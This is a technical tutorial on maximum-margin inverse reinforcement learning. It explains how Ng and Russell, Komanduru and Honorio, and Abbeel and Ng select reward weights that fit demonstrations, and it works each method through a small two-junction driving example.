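# Maximum-margin selection among reward weights that fit demonstrations

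## Linear rewards and the weights that fit a demonstration

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, a number for each situation, and a program searches for behavior that collects as much of it as possible. In IRL, the program is given a demonstration by a person or other expert and looks for a reward under which that behavior would be the best available. Usually many rewards qualify, and the maximum-margin criterion selects one under which the demonstration scores higher than its alternatives by as much as possible.

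Driving is the standard example of why inferring reward weights from demonstrations is useful, because showing someone how to drive is easier than writing down the weights. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) list some of what a highway driver trades off: following distance, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, speed, a slight preference for the middle lane, and a dislike of frequent lane changes. They remark that they can both drive, but neither could confidently write down the weights.

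### Policies, values and features

The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (where the car is, what is around it), a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a reward for each state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the car got there. A policy assigns to each state either an action or a probability for each action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 three steps away counts as 0.729. The value of a policy is the expected total discounted reward for following it from the start.

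An IRL learner knows the environment, or can sample from it, and lacks only the reward. Margin methods mostly assume that this reward is a weighted sum of known features:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w1·φ1(s) + w2·φ2(s) + … + wk·φk(s)

Here φ(s) is a list of k numbers that describe the state, and w is the list of weights. The demonstrator acts on the intended weights w*, which the learner never sees.

A linear reward can still depend nonlinearly on the state, because the features themselves may be nonlinear functions of the state, as Brown and Niekum (2018) point out in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For example, the features can include speed squared or a flag for a collision. The main restriction is that someone must supply the right features in advance. Linear rewards remain in use partly because the mathematics depends on them. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*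 (2026) fits weights to answers about preferences rather than to demonstrations, and it keeps the linear form because its geometric tools, such as half-spaces and feasible regions, make sense only for linear rewards.

With a linear reward, the value of a policy π splits into a part that depends on the weights and a part that does not. Abbeel and Ng's derivation takes three lines:

value of π = E[ Σ γ^t R(s_t) ]

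= E[ Σ γ^t w·φ(s_t) ]

= w·E[ Σ γ^t φ(s_t) ] = w·μ(π)

The sums run over time steps t, and E is the average over the random outcomes of following π. The weights are constants, so they can move outside the average. This leaves the policy's feature expectations μ(π), the expected discounted total of each feature when the agent follows π. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value under every w, even if they drive differently. The same holds when the reward depends on the action as well as the state, with features that describe state-action pairs.

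### Optimality as a list of inequalities

Write μ_E for the demonstrator's feature expectations. The demonstration is optimal under w if no other policy has a higher value, that is, if w·μ_E ≥ w·μ(π) for every policy π. Moving everything to one side gives

w·d ≥ 0, with d = μ_E − μ(π)

The feature difference d is a list of numbers that the learner can compute from a model or estimate from recorded trajectories. Only the weights w are unknown. Since they enter linearly, the demonstration is optimal exactly when w satisfies a set of linear inequalities, one for each alternative.

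The list is long but finite. Suppose an agent flips a coin at the start and then follows one of two policies for good. Abbeel and Ng note that its feature expectations lie on the line between those of the two policies, so the mixture can't do better than the better of them. Every randomized policy has the same feature expectations as some mixture of deterministic ones, so the learner can ignore randomization. But a problem with 100 states and four actions has 4^100 deterministic policies, roughly 10^60. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, derived an optimality condition that needs only 300 inequalities for the same problem, one for each of the three alternative actions in each state. In these inequalities, d is the difference between taking the demonstrated action and taking another action once before returning to the demonstrated policy.

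The two lists are not always equivalent, because the state-by-state list can include states the demonstrator never reaches. What the demonstrator would do in those states does not affect values from the start state.

Each inequality restricts the weight vector to one side of the line (in higher dimensions, the plane) through the origin at right angles to d. The consistent weights, those under which the demonstrated behavior is optimal, are the vectors on the allowed side of every such line. Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023), in *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, describe the same set for costs instead of rewards, with the signs reversed, and observe that it is a cone, meaning that whenever it contains w, it contains every positive multiple of w.

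Brown and Niekum draw such a cone for a grid of six cells, some white and some grey, with one weight for each color and an exit in the upper left corner. The full optimal policy requires both weights to be negative, so that the agent hurries to the exit, and the grey weight to be low enough to justify a detour around the grey cell from the top right corner. A single demonstrated path from a less informative starting cell leaves a wider cone, which includes equal weights for the two colors. If the demonstrator had started in the top right corner, one path would have given the same cone as the whole policy, so how much a demonstration reveals depends on which choices it contains.

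### Two road junctions

We will use a smaller example from here on. A driver meets two junctions in turn, and reaches the second whatever they do at the first. The trip is short enough that we don't discount rewards (γ = 1). The driver judges trips on two features, minutes saved and comfort, with comfort measured in points.

At the first junction the driver passes up road A for a road that is one minute slower and two comfort points better. At the second the driver passes up road B for a road that is three minutes faster and one comfort point worse. As feature differences, demonstrated road minus alternative, with minutes first:

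d_A = (−1, 2)

d_B = (3, −1)

A trip's features are the sum of the features of its two roads, so the driver's three alternative trips are easy to list. The last column gives the gap in value under the intended weights, w* = (1, 0.6).

| Alternative trip | Feature difference | Condition on the weights | Gap under w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road A, then the demonstrated road | (−1, 2) | −w1 + 2·w2 ≥ 0 | 0.2 |
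| The demonstrated road, then road B | (3, −1) | 3·w1 − w2 ≥ 0 | 2.4 |
| Road A, then road B | (2, 1) | 2·w1 + w2 ≥ 0 | 2.6 |

The third condition is the sum of the other two, so it is redundant. The first junction gives w2 ≥ w1/2, and the second gives w2 ≤ 3·w1. We can infer from the demonstration only that a point of comfort is worth at least half a minute and at most three minutes to the driver.

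On a graph with w1 on the horizontal axis and w2 on the vertical, the consistent weights fill a wedge between the directions 26.6 and 71.6 degrees. This 45-degree wedge covers an eighth of the circle. Under the intended weights, a comfort point is worth 0.6 of a minute, which puts their direction at 31 degrees, less than five degrees from the wedge's lower edge. The driver prefers the comfortable road at the first junction by a gap of only 0.2, but a learner who sees only the choice cannot tell that it was close.

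The literature uses two kinds of gap, and the example is built so that they agree where they overlap. An action gap is the value lost by taking one other action in a state and then returning to the demonstrated policy. A policy gap is the value of the demonstrated policy minus the value of another policy, both measured from the start. Since the driver always reaches both junctions and later rewards count in full, switching to road A alone lowers the value by w·d_A on either measure, and switching to road B alone lowers it by w·d_B. If the driver reached the second junction on only one trip in ten, the action gap there would stay at 2.4 under the intended weights and the policy gap would shrink to 0.24, but the wedge of weights that fit the demonstration would not change.

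For any weights strictly inside the wedge, the demonstrated trip is the single best one, so the learner's choice among them hardly matters at these two junctions. It would matter at a third junction that offered a choice between saving a minute and gaining a point of comfort. The intended weights favor saving the minute, 1 against 0.6, but the weights (1, 2), which fit the demonstration equally well, favor the comfort.

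### Zero weights and the size of the weights

The weight vector w = 0 is in the consistent set whatever the driver does. It gives every trip zero reward, so every inequality holds as 0 ≥ 0 and every trip, including the demonstration, is optimal. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Ng and Russell with first noticing that such a reward explains any behavior. Ng and Russell treat the wider problem, that many rewards make the observed policy optimal, as a central difficulty of IRL, and they propose choosing the reward that best separates the observed policy from other policies. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, a survey of methods for recovering objectives from decisions, give the all-zero reward as the reason IRL needs a well-designed objective such as a margin.

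The size of the weights carries no information either, because only the direction of w affects behavior. Doubling w* to (2, 1.2) doubles the gaps in the table to 0.4, 4.8 and 5.2, but the driver takes exactly the same roads. Without a limit on size, there is no largest possible gap, since doubling any weights with a positive gap doubles the gap. The criterion therefore needs a limit, and the margin is always a gap under that limit. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues fix the length of the vector at 1, which also excludes zero. This loses nothing, because positive multiples of the weights lead to the same decisions.

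Excluding the zero reward does not solve the problem by itself. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate reward for every state-action pair, which amounts to one feature per pair, and requires the rewards to be nonnegative and sum to 1. This rules out the zero reward but allows a constant reward, which also makes every policy tie. A solver given only the constraints may return the constant reward, depending on how it breaks ties. This failure cannot occur with the two junctions, because d_A and d_B point in different directions and no nonzero w is perpendicular to both. A milder failure is still possible. At exactly 26.6 degrees, the demonstrated road at the first junction ties with road A, and at 71.6 degrees, the demonstrated road at the second ties with road B. Weights on either edge count as consistent, but a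 driver who followed them might not repeat the demonstration.

The opposite problem can also occur, where too few weight vectors fit. If the driver had passed up a third road that was both faster and more comfortable than the one taken, every nonzero weight vector in the wedge would fail the new inequality, leaving only zero. Real demonstrators make such choices, so a usable method needs some way to tolerate them.

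### What a margin method has to decide

The reward with the largest margin depends on the comparison set, meaning the alternatives over which the margin is measured, and methods define this set differently. Ng and Russell's program uses the other actions in each state, while other methods use whole policies. Abbeel and Ng compare the expert with the policies that their algorithm has found so far. Maximum margin planning, a 2006 method by Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, compares the demonstrated behavior with all other policies. Kim and colleagues use only one policy, selecting the reward that maximizes the gap between their demonstrators' average behavior and a baseline policy that they assume to be much worse.

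With more than one alternative, the method has to combine the gaps. Abbeel and Ng maximize the smallest gap. Ng and Russell's program, as Chan and colleagues summarize it, sums the gap between the demonstrated action and the next best one over all states. Under the intended weights, the gaps at the two junctions are 0.2 and 2.4, so the smallest is 0.2 and the sum is 2.6. The sum would still be 2.4 if the first junction were a tie.

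Two methods with the same demonstration and the same comparison set can select different weights solely because they limit the size of the weights differently. Abbeel and Ng cap the Euclidean length of w at 1, while Ng and Russell's program subtracts a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the rewards. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both have an absolute sum of 1, but their Euclidean lengths are 1 and about 0.71. A cap on the absolute sum therefore limits vectors that mix several features to shorter lengths, and so smaller gaps, than vectors that rely on one feature.

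Finally, the required gap may be the same for every alternative or may vary. Abbeel and Ng use the same gap for all of them. Arora and Doshi explain that maximum margin planning adds a loss for mismatch with the demonstrated behavior to the constraints, so the required gap is larger for policies that differ more from that behavior. For the driver, the gap could be larger for the trip that takes both road A and road B than for a trip that differs at one junction. The next sections cover these choices in turn, beginning with margins between single actions.

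## Margins between single actions in linear-programming inverse reinforcement learning

Ng and Russell mostly measure the margin by action gaps, which compare the policy's action with one alternative at a time. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* contains three algorithms. Two assume that the learner knows the whole policy. One of these gives each state its own reward, and the other makes the reward a weighted sum of features. The third algorithm needs only recorded trajectories and compares whole policies.

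### The optimality condition

In the version with one reward per state, the actions are numbered so that the demonstrated action is a1 in every state. P_a is the table of transition probabilities for action a, whose row i gives the probability of landing in each state after taking a in state i. R lists the rewards, and V lists the values of following the demonstrated policy from each state.

By Bellman's optimality principle, a policy is optimal if and only if no single departure from it pays in any state. For state i this means

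R(i) + γ P_a1(i)·V ≥ R(i) + γ P_a(i)·V for every other action a

The reward R(i) depends only on the state, so it cancels from both sides, as does the positive factor γ. This leaves P_a1 V ≥ P_a V, as Oh shows in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The demonstrated action must lead to next states worth at least as much, on average, as those that follow any other action.

V itself depends on R. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of the next state, V = R + γ P_a1 V, and solving for V gives V = (I − γP_a1)^-1 R, where I is the identity matrix. The inverse equals I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + …, so it adds up the discounted chances of being in each state at each later step. Substituting it gives Ng and Russell's condition:

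(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^-1 R ≥ 0 for every a other than a1

Each combination of a state and an alternative action has its own row, which gives one inequality. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write F_ai for the vector that multiplies R in the row for state i and action a. This vector corresponds to the feature difference d, with each state as its own feature. The product F_ai·R is the action gap divided by γ. Since γ is the same for every row, dividing by it doesn't change how the gaps compare.

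A two-room example shows what the matrices do. From either room, a robot can choose which room to be in next, and it always chooses room 2. The condition requires room 2 to be worth at least as much as room 1. The robot collects R1 if it starts in room 1 or R2 if it starts in room 2, and it is in room 2 from then on. Only the first reward differs, so the condition reduces to R2 ≥ R1.

Now suppose the robot shuttles between the rooms forever. Its choice in room 1 requires V2 ≥ V1, and its choice in room 2 requires V1 ≥ V2. So V1 = V2, which requires R1 = R2. Such a constant reward fits every policy, as Juneja (2020) notes in a review of the paper, because each row of P_a1 and P_a sums to 1 and the differences cancel.

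### The linear program

To choose among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell solve the following problem:

maximize Σ_i min_a (F_ai·R) − λ Σ_i |R_i|

subject to F_ai·R ≥ 0 for every state i and every other action a, and |R_i| ≤ Rmax

The minimum is the gap to the next best action in each state, and the first sum adds these gaps over all states. The second sum, the L1 norm of R, penalizes large rewards with a strength λ that the user sets. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the field, this penalty encourages a solution with nonzero rewards in only a few states.

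Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, teaches a variant that adds up the gaps to all the other actions, not only the next best. The difference matters when a state has one disastrous alternative. For a driver, steering into a wall adds a huge gap to Parr's sum, so rewards that punish walls raise the sum a lot, even though nobody doubted that the driver would avoid them. In Ng and Russell's sum, the wall counts only if it is the next best option. Both sums count each state once, however rarely the demonstrator visits it.

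The cap Rmax is necessary even with the penalty, because doubling R doubles both the gaps and the penalty. With the cap, the program returns a reward of zero everywhere if λ is too large, and otherwise a reward that reaches Rmax in at least one state.

The penalty also determines the overall level of the rewards. Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change the gaps, but among these shifts, the sum of the rewards' absolute values is smallest when the median reward is zero. In a grid where one square is the goal and the other 24 have equal rewards, the penalty therefore sets those 24 rewards to zero and leaves a single nonzero reward at the goal.

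Juneja asks how a program that maximizes a sum of minimums can be linear. A standard substitution makes it so. For each state, it introduces a new variable t_i and requires t_i ≤ F_ai·R for every alternative action. Maximizing the sum of the t_i raises each one until it equals the smallest gap. For the absolute values, the substitution introduces u_i with u_i ≥ R_i and u_i ≥ −R_i, and subtracts λ times their sum, which lowers each u_i to |R_i|. The program is now linear in R, t and u. With 100 states and four actions, it has 300 variables and 700 inequalities: 300 for the gaps, 100 to keep every t_i at or above zero, 200 for the absolute values and 100 for the cap. Standard solvers handle that easily. The substitution works only because the program maximizes minimums and penalizes absolute values. Maximizing the largest gap would not be a linear program.

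### The two junctions under the penalty

The same objective applies to the driver's two weights if each is limited to between −1 and 1. The gaps at the junctions are −w1 + 2·w2 and 3·w1 − w2, and they sum to 2·w1 + w2, so the program is

maximize 2·w1 + w2 − λ(|w1| + |w2|)

subject to both gaps being at least zero. The answer depends on λ:

| Penalty | Chosen weights | Gap at the first junction | Gap at the second junction | A comfort point in minutes |
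|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ below 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| λ between 1 and 5/3 | (1, 0.5) | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| λ above 5/3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Raising the comfort weight w2 by one unit adds 2 to the first gap and subtracts 1 from the second, so the total gap grows by 1 and the penalty grows by λ. Once λ passes 1, the penalty outweighs the gain, and the program lowers w2 until it reaches the optimality constraint at the first junction, where the demonstrated road only ties with road A. The resulting weights (1, 0.5) have a total gap of 2.5 and an absolute sum of 1.5, so the penalty exceeds the total gap once λ passes 2.5/1.5 = 5/3. A user who wants the simplest nonzero reward would set λ just under that threshold and get the tie.

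The weights (1, 0.5) are closer than (1, 1) to the intended weights, since the driver values a comfort point at 0.6 of a minute. But they tie the demonstrated road with road A at the first junction, so a car that follows them could take either.

A sum of gaps allows this because a loss of 0.5 at the first junction and a gain of 0.5 at the second leave the total unchanged, so a smaller penalty improves the objective. Maximizing the smallest gap under the same limits gives (0.75, 1), with a gap of 1.25 at both junctions. The total of 2.5 is less than the 3 that (1, 1) achieves, but neither junction is close to a tie.

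Ties can occur even without a penalty (λ = 0). Suppose the demonstrated road at the second junction were three minutes faster and three comfort points worse than road B, so that d_B = (3, −3). The gaps would then sum to 2·w1 − w2, and the program would lower the comfort weight to 0.5, giving weights of (1, 0.5) and gaps of 0 and 1.5. At (1, 0.8), the smallest gap would be 0.6, the largest possible. A linear program's solution usually lies at a corner of the allowed region, where several constraints hold with equality. Some of the constraints here require a gap to be at least zero, so equality in one of them is a tie.

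### Features and sampled states

A separate reward for each state is impractical when there are many states or the state space is continuous, so Ng and Russell's second algorithm represents the reward as a weighted sum of features. Values are linear in the weights, so the algorithm can still require the expected V after the demonstrated action to be at least the expected V after any other action.

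There are too many states to write down every inequality, so the algorithm checks only a finite sample of them. The features may also be too crude for any useful weights to satisfy all the inequalities, so, as Parr explains, the program replaces the hard constraints with a soft penalty and bounds the weights. In Sambuz's lecture slides, *1. Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning 2. Apprenticeship*, the penalty counts a gap x as x if it is zero or more and as 2x if it is negative. The program stays linear because the result is always the smaller of x and 2x.

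The driver example shows the benefit of the soft version. If we add a third junction where the demonstrated road was half a minute slower and 0.2 points less comfortable than the alternative, that choice is a mistake under any weights that fit the first two junctions. Hard constraints then allow only zero weights. The soft version, with no L1 penalty, returns (1, 1). These weights violate the constraint at the new junction by 0.7, which counts as 1.4 in the objective, against gaps of 1 and 2 at the other junctions.

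Still, a factor of 2 penalizes violations without ruling them out. A violation improves the objective if it adds more than twice its size to the margins elsewhere, and this can happen even when some weights fit the whole demonstration.

### Trajectories and whole policies

The third algorithm uses recorded trajectories to estimate μ_E and a simulator to get μ for any other policy, so it doesn't need the demonstrator's policy or a table of transition probabilities. As The Gradient describes it, the algorithm starts with one randomly generated policy as the comparison set. It solves a linear program for the weights that maximize the total difference in value between the demonstrator and each policy in the set. It then finds the best policy for those weights by ordinary reinforcement learning, adds it to the set and repeats. According to Juneja, the process ends when the best policy is close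 enough to the demonstrated one. The linear program still doubles the penalty for negative gaps, but each gap is now a difference in value between policies.

In the two-junction example, suppose the first policy in the set takes road A and then the demonstrated road. With only this policy in the set, the program maximizes −w1 + 2·w2 and picks (−1, 1), which rewards delay. The best trip under those weights takes the demonstrated road and then road B, because road B is slower and more comfortable. Adding that trip to the set changes the objective to 2·w1 + w2, and the next weights are (1, 1). The demonstrated trip is the best one under these weights, so the search ends after two rounds.

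The result is worse if the driver reaches the second junction on only one trip in ten. The policy gap for road B shrinks to a tenth, and in the second round the weights (−1, 1) score 3 at the first junction and −0.4 at the second. Doubling the violation brings their total to 2.2, while (1, 1) scores only 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. The program therefore keeps (−1, 1), which contradicts the demonstration, even though a wedge of weights fits it. If the algorithm adds the same losing policy to the set again, so that its gap counts twice, the answer moves to (1/3, 1), where the demonstrated road ties with road B.

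Parr calls this algorithm not very practical or efficient, but an important first step. Abbeel and Ng keep its loop but maximize the smallest gap instead of the sum, and they cap the Euclidean length of the weights.

### The gridworld and mountain-car experiments

Ng and Russell tested the algorithms on small problems for which they had chosen the reward, so they could compare it with the recovered one. In the first problem, an agent starts in the lower left corner of a five-by-five grid and receives a reward of 1 in the upper right corner. It can move in the four compass directions, but each move has a 30 percent chance of going in a random direction instead. The program's inputs were the optimal policy and the transition probabilities. The recovered reward became simpler as λ increased, which The Gradient illustrates with a figure from the paper. Shaz-5's later reimplementation, *Inverse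 Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, recovered a reward close to the true one from a trained agent's policy.

The mountain-car problem tests the version with features. A car starts in a valley and has to reach the top of a hill, receiving a reward of -1 per step until it arrives. The state is the car's continuous position and velocity. The features are 26 evenly spaced bell-shaped functions of position, so the recovered reward can take almost any smooth shape along the track but can't depend on velocity. Shaz-5 reports that the result captures the structure of the true reward. Sambuz's slides also describe a variant with the goal at the bottom of the valley, a reward of 1 there and a discount factor of 0.99.

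For the trajectory algorithm, Ng and Russell used a continuous version of the grid, a square with sides of length 1. Each action moves the agent 0.2 in one direction, with random noise of up to 0.1 added to each coordinate, and the reward is 1 in a corner region with sides of 0.2. They used 225 bell-shaped features, a discount factor of 0.9, and 5,000 simulated trajectories of 30 steps for each policy. According to Sambuz's slides, the best policy for the recovered reward disagreed by 3 to 10 percent with the policy that was optimal for the true reward, but the two did not differ significantly in quality under the true reward. The disagreements apparently occurred where the choice of action mattered little.

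These results show that the programs run and give sensible answers on problems of this size. They are weaker evidence that the heuristics find the right reward in general. The grid has only one rewarded square, so a penalty that favors few nonzero rewards is bound to look good there. A reward that combines many small considerations, like the highway driver's, would be a harder test of the L1 penalty.

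### Requiring a fixed gap everywhere

Ties are a more serious problem when the learner has to estimate the transition probabilities, as it usually does. Suppose the learner estimates d_A as (−1, 2) and chooses the weights (1, 0.5), but the true difference is (−1.01, 2). The gap at the first junction is then −0.01, and a car that follows these weights will take road A.

Komanduru and Honorio repair this by requiring the same minimum gap in every state and for every alternative action:

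minimize Σ_i |R_i|

subject to F_ai·R ≥ 1 for every state i and every other action a

They describe this as an L1-regularized one-class support vector machine. A support vector machine is a standard method for separating groups of points as widely as possible, and here it separates the points F_ai from the origin. The required gap of 1 is arbitrary, because any reward with strictly positive gaps can be scaled until its smallest gap is 1. Minimizing the sum of the reward's absolute values while requiring every gap to be at least 1 is equivalent to fixing that sum at 1 and maximizing the smallest gap. The margin is therefore the smallest gap, whereas Ng and Russell used the sum of the gaps, and the method no longer needs λ or Rmax. The zero reward fails the constraints because all its gaps are 0.

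For the driver, the program gives the weights (0.6, 0.8), with a gap of exactly 1 at both junctions. These weights have the same direction as (0.75, 1), which maximized the smallest gap earlier.

The method works only if some reward makes the demonstrated policy strictly better than every alternative. Komanduru and Honorio call a problem β-strictly separable if there is a reward R* whose absolute values sum to 1 and for which F_ai·R* ≥ β > 0 for every state and every other action. In the driver's case, rescaling (0.6, 0.8) to an absolute sum of 1 gives gaps of 1/1.4, so β can be as large as 0.71. The shuttling robot's problem fails this condition for every β because all rewards that fit its behavior produce ties. In such problems, even the smallest estimation error can determine whether any informative reward fits, and Komanduru and Honorio conclude that no finite number of samples would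 be enough. The constraints also have no slack, so one clear mistake by the demonstrator leaves the program with no solution, whereas Ng and Russell's hard version would return zero.

When the condition does hold, the proof that the method tolerates estimation errors is short. Suppose each entry of the estimated F_ai is within ε of the true one, and let R̂ be the program's solution for the estimates. Replacing the estimates by the true values can lower a gap by at most ε times the absolute sum of R̂, so every true gap is at least

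1 − ε·Σ_i |R̂_i|

The remaining step is to bound the absolute sum of R̂. R* still has gaps of at least β − ε under the estimates, so R* divided by β − ε satisfies all the constraints. Its absolute sum is 1/(β − ε), and R̂ has the smallest absolute sum of any reward that satisfies them, so the sum for R̂ is at most 1/(β − ε). Each true gap for R̂ is therefore at least 1 − ε/(β − ε), which is zero or more whenever ε ≤ β/2. For the driver, the learner could misjudge every entry of d_A and d_B by up to 0.35 and still recover weights that make the demonstrated trip optimal.

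The learner doesn't know β in advance but can use the same argument to check the result afterward. If the absolute sum of R̂ is well below 1/ε, the true gaps are very likely positive.

The final step is to ask how many samples make ε small enough. Let n be the number of states, k the number of actions, and D the largest number of states that one action can lead to from any state. Let α be a lower bound on the chance of reaching each state from the start in one step. Komanduru and Honorio prove that the recovered reward makes the demonstrated policy optimal with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of samples m satisfies

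m ≥ (64 / (α·β²)) · (((D − 1)γ + 1) / (1 − γ)²)² · log(4nk/δ)

For fixed γ and α, the number of samples required grows with D²·log(nk)/β², so halving the available margin β quadruples it. An earlier version of the paper had n in place of D, so the improvement is large when there are many states but each action leads to only a few of them.

In the experiments, β was about 0.0032. With five states, five actions, γ = 0.1, the most favorable α of 0.2, and 95 percent confidence, the formula gives about 700 million samples. That number is sufficient but not necessary, and it is no guide for planning real data collection.

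Komanduru and Honorio tested their program on randomly generated problems, 30 with five states and five actions and 30 with seven of each, all with γ = 0.1. They estimated the transition probabilities from simulated trajectories, gave the same estimates to their own program and to Ng and Russell's, and checked whether each recovered reward satisfied every inequality under the true probabilities. With enough samples, their program succeeded in almost 100 percent of trials, while Ng and Russell's succeeded far less often. Komanduru and Honorio also ran 20 problems with ten states and ten actions.

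Ties would explain why more data did not fix the older program. If a gap is exactly zero under the estimates, the true gap is about as likely to be negative as positive. More samples shrink the estimation error without improving those odds, and a reward with several ties succeeds only if none of the true gaps is negative.

The comparison favors the newer method in some ways. The authors checked that all the problems were strictly separable, as their theorem requires. They also used a discount factor of 0.1, so a reward three steps away counts for only a thousandth of its undiscounted value. The test would accept a reward of zero, which satisfies every inequality. The older program failed because it returned nonzero rewards that were slightly wrong.

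The theorem and the test concern whether the recovered reward reproduces the policy, not how close it is to the demonstrator's own reward. The weights (0.6, 0.8) reproduce both of the driver's choices by a clear margin, but they value a comfort point at 1.33 minutes, more than twice the driver's 0.6. At the third junction described earlier, where the choice is between saving one minute and gaining one comfort point, a car with these weights would take the comfortable road, unlike the driver.

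## Margins between whole policies in Abbeel and Ng's two algorithms

Abbeel and Ng look for a policy that performs nearly as well as the demonstrator under the intended weights, whatever those are, rather than trying to recover the demonstrator's reward. Since feature expectations determine value, they only need to find a policy whose feature expectations are close to μ_E. Both algorithms in their 2004 paper compute weights, but mainly to decide which policy to try next.

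How close is close enough follows from one inequality. For any policy π and any weights w,

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖

where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. Abbeel and Ng assume that the absolute values of the intended weights sum to at most 1, so their length is at most 1 too. A policy whose feature expectations lie within ε of the demonstrator's then has a value within ε of the demonstrator's.

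### The max-margin loop

The learner needs an estimate of μ_E, a planner that finds the best policy for any given reward, and a way to compute or simulate a policy's feature expectations. The loop runs as follows:

1. Pick any policy, compute its feature expectations, and make it the first member of the comparison set.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy in the set by as much as possible. Call the smallest gap t.
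3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise find the best policy for these weights, add it to the set, and go back to step 2.

Where Ng and Russell's trajectory algorithm adds up the gaps, the second step maximizes the smallest one:

maximize t

subject to w·(μ_E − μ_j) ≥ t for every policy j in the set, and ‖w‖ ≤ 1

The limit on Euclidean length involves squares, so this is a quadratic program rather than a linear one. If some weights give a positive t, the learner can instead require every gap to be at least 1 and minimize ‖w‖². Komanduru and Honorio do this with absolute values in place of squares.

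Abbeel and Ng point out that a support vector machine solves the same problem if μ_E is labeled +1 and the policies found so far are labeled −1. The weight vector is the unit vector perpendicular to the separating plane, and t is the width of the empty strip between the two groups.

In the fourth step, the planner plans as if w were the true reward. The policy it returns is worth at least as much under w as the demonstrator's, provided the learner could also do what the demonstrator does. The gap between the demonstrator's policy and the new one is therefore zero or negative under w, so w no longer has a positive margin once the new policy joins the set.

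When the loop stops, the learner has a set of policies rather than a single one. A small t guarantees that for any weights of length at most 1, at least one policy in the set comes within ε of the demonstrator, but which one depends on the weights. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a designer look through the policies and pick an acceptable one. Alternatively, the designer can solve another quadratic program to find the mixture of policies whose feature expectations are nearest to μ_E, then draw one policy from that mixture at random at the start of each run. With k features, a mixture of k + 1 policies is always enough.

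### The margin as a distance

The margin t equals the distance from μ_E to the hull of the found policies, which is the set of feature expectations that mixtures of those policies can achieve.

To see why, let μ̄ be the point of the hull nearest to μ_E. The gap against a mixture is the weighted average of the gaps against its members, so the smallest gap can't exceed the gap against μ̄. For weights of length at most 1, the gap against μ̄ is at most ‖μ_E − μ̄‖, so the margin can't exceed this distance.

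The unit-length weights w that point from μ̄ toward μ_E achieve it, because their gap against μ̄ equals the distance and no policy in the set has a smaller gap. A policy with a smaller gap would lie on the demonstrator's side of the plane through μ̄ perpendicular to w. Mixing a little of that policy into μ̄ would then give a point closer to μ_E, which is impossible because μ̄ is the nearest point.

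This gives a formula for the weights:

w = (μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ_E − μ̄‖

A feature gets a positive weight if the demonstrator collects more of it than the learner's best mixture so far, and a negative weight if the demonstrator collects less.

### The projection method

Abbeel and Ng's second algorithm avoids the quadratic program by storing one point in place of the whole hull. The point μ̄ starts at the feature expectations of the first policy, and each round does the following:

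w = μ_E − μ̄, and t = ‖w‖

μ_new = feature expectations of the best policy for w

λ = (μ_new − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ_new − μ̄‖²

μ̄ ← μ̄ + λ(μ_new − μ̄)

The last two lines move μ̄ to the point closest to μ_E on the straight line through μ̄ and the new policy's feature expectations. This takes two dot products and a division. The weights do not have length 1, but this does not affect the policy the planner returns.

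*Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) identified this procedure as the method Frank and Wolfe published in 1956 for minimizing a convex function over a convex set. Each step of the method computes the direction of steepest descent, finds the point of the set furthest in that direction, and moves toward it. Here the function is half the squared distance to μ_E, the set is the hull of all policies, and the direction of steepest descent from μ̄ is μ_E − μ̄, which is the weight vector w. Finding the furthest point means finding the best policy for the reward w. A planner can do this without listing all the hull's corners, of which there may be 4^100.

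In this reading, w is the negative gradient of an error. Zahavy and colleagues also point out that λ can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 when μ_E is only an estimate, so the learner has to clip it to keep μ̄ a mixture of real policies. They add that a learner that updates the mixing probabilities along with μ̄ doesn't need the quadratic program at the end either.

### The two junctions

For the driver, it is simplest to measure each trip's features relative to the demonstrated trip, which puts μ_E at (0, 0). The trip that takes only road B is then at (−3, 1), the trip that takes only road A at (1, −2), and the trip that takes both at (−2, −1). Starting from the trip that takes only road B, the projection method runs like this:

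| Round | Weights | t | Best trip under these weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, −1) | 3.16 | Road A, then the demonstrated road |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | The demonstrated trip |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | None needed, the loop stops |

The weights in round 1 penalize comfort because the only trip the learner had tried was more comfortable than the driver's. The demonstration contains no evidence that the driver dislikes comfort. Under these weights, the planner produces a fast, uncomfortable trip, which errs in the opposite direction. The mixture of the two bad trips nearest to the demonstration uses the road A trip 60 percent of the time. It lies at (−0.6, −0.8), exactly 1 away from the demonstration. The weights (0.6, 0.8) point from this mixture to the demonstration, and the demonstrated trip is the best one under them.

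The learner has to keep the earlier trip in the comparison. If it compared the driver only with the latest trip, it would alternate between the same two trips forever. The weights (3, −1) would lead to the trip with road A, and comparing the driver with that trip would give the weights (−1, 2), which would lead back to the trip with road B.

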